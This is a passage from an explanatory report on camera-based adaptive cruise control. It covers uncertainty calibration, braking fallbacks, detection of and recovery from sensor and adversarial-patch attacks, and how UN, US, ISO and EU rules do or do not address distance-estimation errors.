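*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes in the surroundings by using conditions the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or road visibility. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the current conditions, and the controller adds a further margin because those data are imperfect. In simulations with moving obstacles, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed calibration set, but the uncertainty was about where the obstacles would go, not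 how far away they were. The method could help ACC in fog if the car can measure visibility. It would help less with an overturned lorry or an altered image, because such measurements don't describe either one.

Adaptive conformal prediction can be used without knowing what has changed. It recalculates the quantile while the system runs, widening the intervals after one misses the true value. According to Rahaman and colleagues, such methods guarantee coverage only on average over time, so they don't ensure safety at any particular moment. They also require checking whether each interval contained the true value. A system that predicts another car's movement can check this a moment later, but a camera-only car never gets the true distance. Radar could supply it, at least when it has found the right vehicle.

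*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) points out that symmetric intervals can make a controller more cautious than necessary. Only an overestimate of the distance risks a collision with the vehicle ahead. If errors follow a bell curve, covering 80% of cases takes a margin of 1.28σ on each side, but only 0.84σ if the controller guards against overestimates alone.

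### Leaving room, handing over or braking

When the controller can't find a safe plan, or a detector reports an unfamiliar scene, the car needs a fallback. The mildest is to increase the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the alarm is false, the journey takes slightly longer and another car may cut in. But a longer gap takes time to open. At 30 m/s, increasing the time headway from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds requires another 30 m, which takes at least 10 seconds to open if the car drives 3 m/s slower than the lead vehicle. Increasing the gap therefore works when fog thickens gradually, but not when a stopped vehicle suddenly comes into view.

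Handing control to the driver puts a better observer in charge if the driver is watching. The car must still act in the meantime, because the driver may take several seconds to respond or may not respond at all. If ACC switches off while it is slowing the car, the braking stops just as the danger increases. ACC can avoid this by continuing to brake gently until the driver takes over.

Full braking is the last resort in the Michigan design. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a safety override takes over when the worst case within the prediction interval breaks a safety requirement. Full braking is clearly better than continuing if the obstacle is real, but in a false alarm it risks a rear-end collision.

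Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 30 m behind it both travel at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. If the ego vehicle releases the brakes after one second, the gap shrinks by about 9 m and the cars don't collide. If it keeps braking, the car behind hits it 4.1 seconds after it started braking, at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

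How long the car brakes therefore matters as much as how hard it brakes. A controller that brakes firmly and checks again every 0.1 seconds can release the brakes when a false alarm ends. This is consistent with Tesla's phantom braking, where the cars slowed for only a few seconds and NHTSA identified no collisions. But releasing the brakes early is risky during an attack, because the attacker may have made the estimate look normal again.

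### Recovering after an attack

Two 2026 papers study how ACC should respond to false data from sources other than a camera. In *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, an attacker falsifies the ego vehicle's speed data. A detector monitors messages on the vehicle's internal network. When it raises an alarm, the vehicle brakes and does not release the brakes.

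The paper proves that this prevents a collision under several assumptions. The gap at the start of the attack must be at least

hv + v²/(2a)

where h is a reaction time, v the ego speed and a the braking rate. The first term is the distance the car covers before the alarm, and the second is its stopping distance. If the alarm comes within h seconds and the car has not sped up, the remaining gap is long enough to stop even if the lead vehicle is stationary.

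This stopping-distance argument also applies to cameras, because it doesn't depend on what raised the alarm, but its assumptions are much harder to meet in ordinary ACC driving. At 60 mph, with h = 1.5 seconds and a = 3.4 m/s², the required gap is 146 m, while openpilot's average following distances in Chen and colleagues' 50 mph tests were 24 to 30 m. The proof also assumes a perfect detector. In simulations with imperfect detectors, the time until a crash rose markedly once accuracy passed about 95%, but the published curve shows only one run per setting.

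The permanent braking would be a poor response to camera alarms, which may often be false. The model includes only the ego vehicle and the one ahead, so it leaves out the risk of being hit from behind. A detector that checks network messages would also miss an altered image if every message has the correct form and a plausible value.

*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the emergency stop. It checks whether the reported gap and speeds fit normal car-following behaviour, using a standard model to calculate how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to the gap, the relative speed and its own speed. If any of these responses falls outside the range found in attack-free simulations, a neural network reconstructs a plausible state from recent data and chooses a new speed.

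Yang and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a 300 m ring road, with 30-second attacks, and tested the trigger ten times for each of six attack types. The trigger detected every attack. The detection delay was under 0.1 seconds for five types, including one that made the ACC system overlook the vehicles directly ahead and follow a more distant one. After recovery, the smallest gap was on average within 0.3 m of its value without an attack. They don't report how often the trigger would activate during normal driving outside the calibration data.

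The trigger could work for a camera that suddenly loses the lead vehicle, because the reported gap would jump in much the same way. Gradual errors are harder to detect. When the attacker froze the reported ego speed at its current value, the first readings looked normal and detection took 8.7 seconds on average. Zhou and colleagues designed their camera attack to avoid sudden jumps as well. At 11.2 m/s, the closing speed in their main scenario, a car would close 97 m in 8.7 seconds, which is more than the initial gap of 75 m.

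The recovery step is also difficult to use in a camera-only car. Yang and colleagues' method updates the gap using the lead vehicle's actual speed, which a camera-only car doesn't have when its images are altered. The car would need radar or a message from the lead vehicle to get it.

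## What do vehicle regulations and standards require?

The binding vehicle rules mostly require tests of whether the whole car avoids a collision in a few set situations, usually in good visibility. If they cover rain, darkness or unusual vehicles at all, they rely on the manufacturer's own analysis. None of the main vehicle regulations and standards limits the error in a camera's distance estimate or requires a test with an adversarial patch.

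UN Regulations are legally binding in the countries that apply them, including EU member states, the UK and Japan. The United States has its own Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary, but manufacturers often follow them to show that they took reasonable care.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

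The EU uses type approval, which means a manufacturer must get approval from a national authority before selling a new model. The authority examines documents and carries out or witnesses tests. Approval from one member state is valid in all of them, and the authority can withdraw it if later cars don't conform.

In the US, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets every applicable FMVSS, and NHTSA tests some cars afterwards. But a manufacturer may not sell a car that it can't certify, and NHTSA gave this as a reason for delaying its emergency-braking rule. In a notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worried that some vehicles would be impossible to certify and "therefore prohibited from sale".

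No US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard covers adaptive cruise control, so manufacturers don't have to certify its distance estimates. Regulation relies mainly on recalls. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall the cars even if they meet every standard, and must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists. NHTSA can also order a recall, but must first show that a defect exists, and its inquiries into Tesla and Ford have taken years. Recalls can address any danger, but only once the cars are on the road, whereas type approval can stop a dangerous system before it is sold if the authority thinks to examine the relevant behavior.

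### What the ISO standards ask for

ISO 15622, the performance standard for ACC, sets a minimum time gap of 0.8 seconds and limits automatic braking at motorway speeds to 3.5 m/s², the same limit that openpilot uses. Its tests measure how far away the system detects a target vehicle, whether it follows the right one of two vehicles, and whether it keeps following in a curve. The tests are run on a dry road with visibility of more than 1 km, so a camera system can pass without being tested in fog or rain. The standard doesn't require ACC to respond to stationary vehicles, as long as the owner's manual says that it doesn't respond to them.

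ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera, network and controller can all work as designed and still misjudge a trailer, because the design isn't good enough for that scene. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. For a camera-based ACC system, the four categories might contain:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
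|---|---|---|
| Known | following a car on a dry road in daylight | following a car in fog that hides its tyres |
| Unknown | an odd paint scheme that has no effect on the estimate | a type of trailer that the network places much too far away, before anyone has noticed |

The manufacturer has to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. It can make a known scenario safer by improving the network, adding a sensor or restricting when ACC operates. It first has to find the unknown ones by driving and running simulations in varied conditions.

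The manufacturer also decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. If it set a limit of one dangerous misjudgement per million hours, it would need about three million hours of representative driving with no such misjudgement to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. A software update that changed the network could make much of that evidence out of date.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it must specify what the training data has to cover, look for gaps and argue from evidence that the network's remaining errors are tolerable. These steps are useful for a distance network, and might have drawn attention earlier to the shortage of stopped cars in comma.ai's training data, for example. But it is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full ISO standard, and it doesn't set an error limit in metres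 either.

### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), comes closest to addressing the failures described here. It covers driver control assistance systems, which control both steering and speed for sustained periods. ACC alone doesn't steer, so it isn't covered. The regulation also excludes steering functions approved under the older UN Regulation 79, even if the car controls its speed at the same time, unless the manufacturer declares them part of a driver control assistance system. The same camera and network could therefore be subject to the regulation in one car and not in another.

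The system must always meet a requirement that says it "shall" do something. If it fails to meet one that says it "shall aim to" do something, the manufacturer must explain why and show that the car is still free from unreasonable risk. The requirements most relevant to ACC use the weaker wording. The system must aim to keep an appropriate distance from other road users and, if it detects a risk of collision, to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. A network that overestimates the distance to the lead vehicle by 15 m may not detect the risk until very late, and the requirement to aim to avoid the collision or reduce its severity doesn't apply until then.

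The regulation's requirements for analysis are stronger. The manufacturer's safety case must consider dangers that a system can create without any fault, for example by misinterpreting its surroundings. The manufacturer must also declare the system's boundaries, taking account of rain, fog and light. The car must try to detect when it has crossed a boundary, then switch to standby and tell the driver. If it can't detect a particular boundary, the manufacturer must convince the authority that this is safe. In effect, UNECE asks for the kind of detector that Cai and Koutsoukos built for heavy rain, but sets no limit on how often it may miss a crossing or raise a false alarm.

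For each track scenario, such as a stationary or slower vehicle ahead, the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the car avoids a collision. It must have evidence that the car succeeds in at least 90% of such tests. The authority's own check is much less demanding. The car passes if it succeeds twice, and it gets a third attempt if it fails one of the first two. A car that succeeds only 70% of the time would pass this check with a probability of

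0.7² + 2 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

The track runs alone therefore can't confirm the 90% figure, and the approval depends heavily on the manufacturer's documents.

The basic tests are still closer to real crashes than some earlier ones. In the cut-out test, a lead vehicle travelling at 50 km/h changes lanes 3 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, while the car behind travels at 70 km/h. Unlike Euro NCAP's version, this test reveals a stationary vehicle, as may have happened in Philadelphia, although the Ford there was going much faster. The authority must also run variations, such as a different type of stationary vehicle or one positioned off-centre. None of the variations listed for vehicles ahead involves rain or darkness. For conditions within the declared boundaries that the authority doesn't test, the manufacturer must show during the audit that the car remains under safe control.

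The driver-monitoring rules address some of the weaknesses the NTSB found in Ford's system. The car must prompt the driver to look at the road within 5 seconds of the driver looking away, which is no stricter than Ford's timer. But a glance at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, and the manufacturer must have a strategy for drivers who look away repeatedly.

In early 2026, a UNECE working party submitted a new series of amendments to the regulation for a vote planned for June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the changes to driver monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring these systems too close to automated driving.

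### Emergency braking in Europe and the US

A car approved under UN Regulation 171 must also have AEB, and the assistance system may not suppress its braking. UN Regulation 152 sets the AEB requirements for cars and light vans. A car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h and reduce the impact speed at up to 60 km/h. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight on a dry road.

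The US standard, FMVSS 127, is much more demanding. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a lead vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h). In the tests above 50 mph (80 km/h), the test driver also brakes, but not hard enough to avoid the collision. The car must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, but the tests with a lead vehicle take place only in daylight, and there are no tests in rain.

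A test like this would catch a 15 m overestimate if it occurred on the track. At 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 9.8 m/s² has to start braking about 25 m before a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. If the AEB system waits until that point and its estimate is 15 m too long, it starts braking at 10 m and hits the vehicle at about 62 km/h. The car fails, and the testers don't need to know whether the camera, the radar or the software was responsible. The test would miss an error that occurs only in the wet or at night.

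Manufacturers don't have to meet FMVSS 127 yet. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The existing dates stand unless the agency completes the change (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*).

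Jacob reports that NHTSA based the delay on preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which AEB didn't consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The low-light result probably comes from pedestrian tests, so it doesn't show how well the cars would detect a vehicle ahead at night.

The proposal would also add procedures for checking that AEB detects a malfunction and warns the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Such a check can reveal a disconnected or blocked sensor, but it wouldn't reveal a network that runs normally and gives the wrong distance.

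### Why the EU AI Act mostly leaves cars alone

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that serve as safety components of products. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions adversarial examples. At first sight, it covers a distance network's failures both in unfamiliar scenes and under small image perturbations.

However, most of the Act's provisions don't apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval law. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to show that its distance network complies with Article 15. Article 15's requirements would apply to cars only through new type-approval rules, and the Commission would decide how to adapt them.

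### A lead vehicle misjudged by 15 m in night rain

Suppose a Level 2 car overestimates the distance to a slower vehicle by 15 m on a wet motorway at night. As the earlier examples showed, this can delay braking until a collision is unavoidable. The duties depend on where the manufacturer sold the car:

| | Approved under UN Regulation 171 | Sold in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee it | the manufacturer must analyse perception errors that occur without a fault, and the authority assesses the analysis | no specific rule; ISO 21448 is voluntary |
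| Test it | no set track test, but the manufacturer must show safe control if night rain is within the declared boundaries | no required test |
| Report it | a crash in which someone needs medical help or an airbag deploys, if the system was on in the last 5 seconds | a crash that meets NHTSA's criteria, if the system was on in the last 30 seconds |
| Correct it | the manufacturer proposes a remedy, and the authority tells other authorities | the manufacturer recalls the cars if there is a safety defect |

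Under UN Regulation 171, a manufacturer that declares heavy rain at night to be within the system's boundaries has to show that the car can handle it. Otherwise, the car should try to recognise those conditions and stop assisting. Either way, the manufacturer has to consider the problem before sale, which no US rule requires. The regulation doesn't apply to a car that has only ACC, and the European manufacturer of such a car has no comparable duty to analyse the distance-estimation error either.

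Reporting is the weakest part of both regulatory systems. Neither requires a report if the driver notices the short gap and brakes in time. UN Regulation 171 requires yearly figures on how often the driver-assistance system switched itself off because it had crossed one of its operating limits. But a system that fails to detect rain won't switch off because of it, so poor detection makes the figure misleadingly low.

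Even after a crash, the manufacturer may not find the cause, because UN Regulation 171 doesn't require the car to store its distance estimates. Without them, a crash caused by a wrong estimate may look like one in which the driver failed to brake, and an authority can't demand a remedy for an error that nobody has identified.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an owner installs openpilot, because the carmaker neither designed nor certified the software that estimates distance. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to guard against unauthorised modification. In the US, Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop on 10 December 2026 about how aftermarket changes affect driver assistance.

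### Is a patch a cybersecurity matter?

Suppose someone causes the same 15 m error by putting a patch on the back of a lorry, without touching the victim's car or sending it any data. UN Regulation 155, the EU's binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity, defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. On a narrow reading, the patch isn't such a threat, because it doesn't alter any component.

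The broader reading seems better because the regulation's own list of threats includes fake satellite-navigation signals, which deceive a car from outside, and a magnet that makes a sensor give a false reading. In both cases the attacker manipulates what a sensor measures, as a patch does. ISO/SAE 21434, the voluntary engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes an attack as a set of deliberate actions that realise a threat, and such actions need not include breaking into a computer. But neither document names adversarial patches, so a manufacturer could leave them out and argue that it had complied.

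ISO 21448 only partly covers images that mislead the camera system, because it excludes cybersecurity threats. The standard applies if an ordinary advertisement on a lorry happens to confuse the network, but if an attacker designed the advertisement to do so, it counts as a security problem, even if the camera receives exactly the same image. The risk is that safety engineers leave such attacks to security engineers, who mainly look for ways into the car's computers.

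UN Regulation 171 reduces this risk for the systems it covers. Its audit must cover both misunderstood surroundings and cyber-attacks that affect safety, and the manufacturer must maintain communication between the departments responsible for each. This makes it hard to justify ignoring patches altogether, although the regulation doesn't require anyone to test them.

A manufacturer that considers patches may reasonably rank them as a low risk, because ISO/SAE 21434 bases risk on both the harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, including the knowledge and equipment it requires. Guo and colleagues' truck patch, for instance, required full knowledge of the victim's ACC system. Zhou and colleagues' attack changes images inside the car, so it clearly falls under the cybersecurity rules. Standard measures such as access controls and authenticated data could help prevent that attack, but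 they don't protect against a printed pattern.

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year, but they can only report an attack that someone has recognised. In the US, a weakness that attackers can exploit may count as a safety defect. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. Those researchers had access to the car's systems, so the case is a less certain precedent for an adversarial patch, which is a pattern placed in the camera's view.

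The person who makes the patch may also be breaking general road-safety law. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to intentionally cause something to be on or over a road, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if this would obviously be dangerous. Whether that covers a pattern that looks harmless to people but distorts a network's distance estimates would be a new question for a court.

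### Should the rules specify sensors?

Regulators generally prefer to specify what a car must do and let the manufacturer decide how. UNECE describes its provisions as "technologically neutral". A rule requiring radar could tie manufacturers to today's equipment and wouldn't guarantee safety, since both Fords in the fatal BlueCruise crashes had radar. A limit on the network's distance error wouldn't guarantee safety either, because the same error can be harmless at long range and disastrous at short range. A collision test is more useful because it measures whether the car avoids a crash.

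Carmakers accept this principle but dispute how strict the requirement should be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told the court that avoiding every collision at up to 62 mph is unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. Its president, John Bozzella, said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". False braking is a concern. Land Line reports that truck drivers described AEB being set off by the shadow of an overpass, though their trucks were much heavier than the vehicles FMVSS 127 covers.

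Safety groups object to the delay, not the tests. NHTSA estimated that the standard would prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. The Russian motoring site 110km.ru reports in *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026) that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety sees a contradiction in supporting driverless cars while calling similar braking technology too immature for family cars. The contradiction is less clear than the group suggests, because a driverless taxi can carry more expensive sensors and stay within a limited area.

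The more fundamental criticism of performance tests is that they reveal little about how a neural network behaves outside the tested conditions. A network that reliably stops the car for a standard target on a dry track may still misjudge an overturned lorry, and a manufacturer that knows the scenarios in advance can train for them. On this view, regulators should also examine the training data, require an independent second sensor or set minimum standards for detecting unfamiliar scenes.

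That criticism is strong against a short, fixed list of clear-weather tests, but it doesn't show that a rule on sensors would work better. Less predictable tests would address it more directly, and UN Regulation 171 already allows them. The authority chooses the speeds, positions and types of target, and may add its own tests. If a manufacturer declares that its system works at night and in rain, the authority could test whether the car stops for a fire engine parked on a wet, dark track, but the regulation doesn't require such a test.
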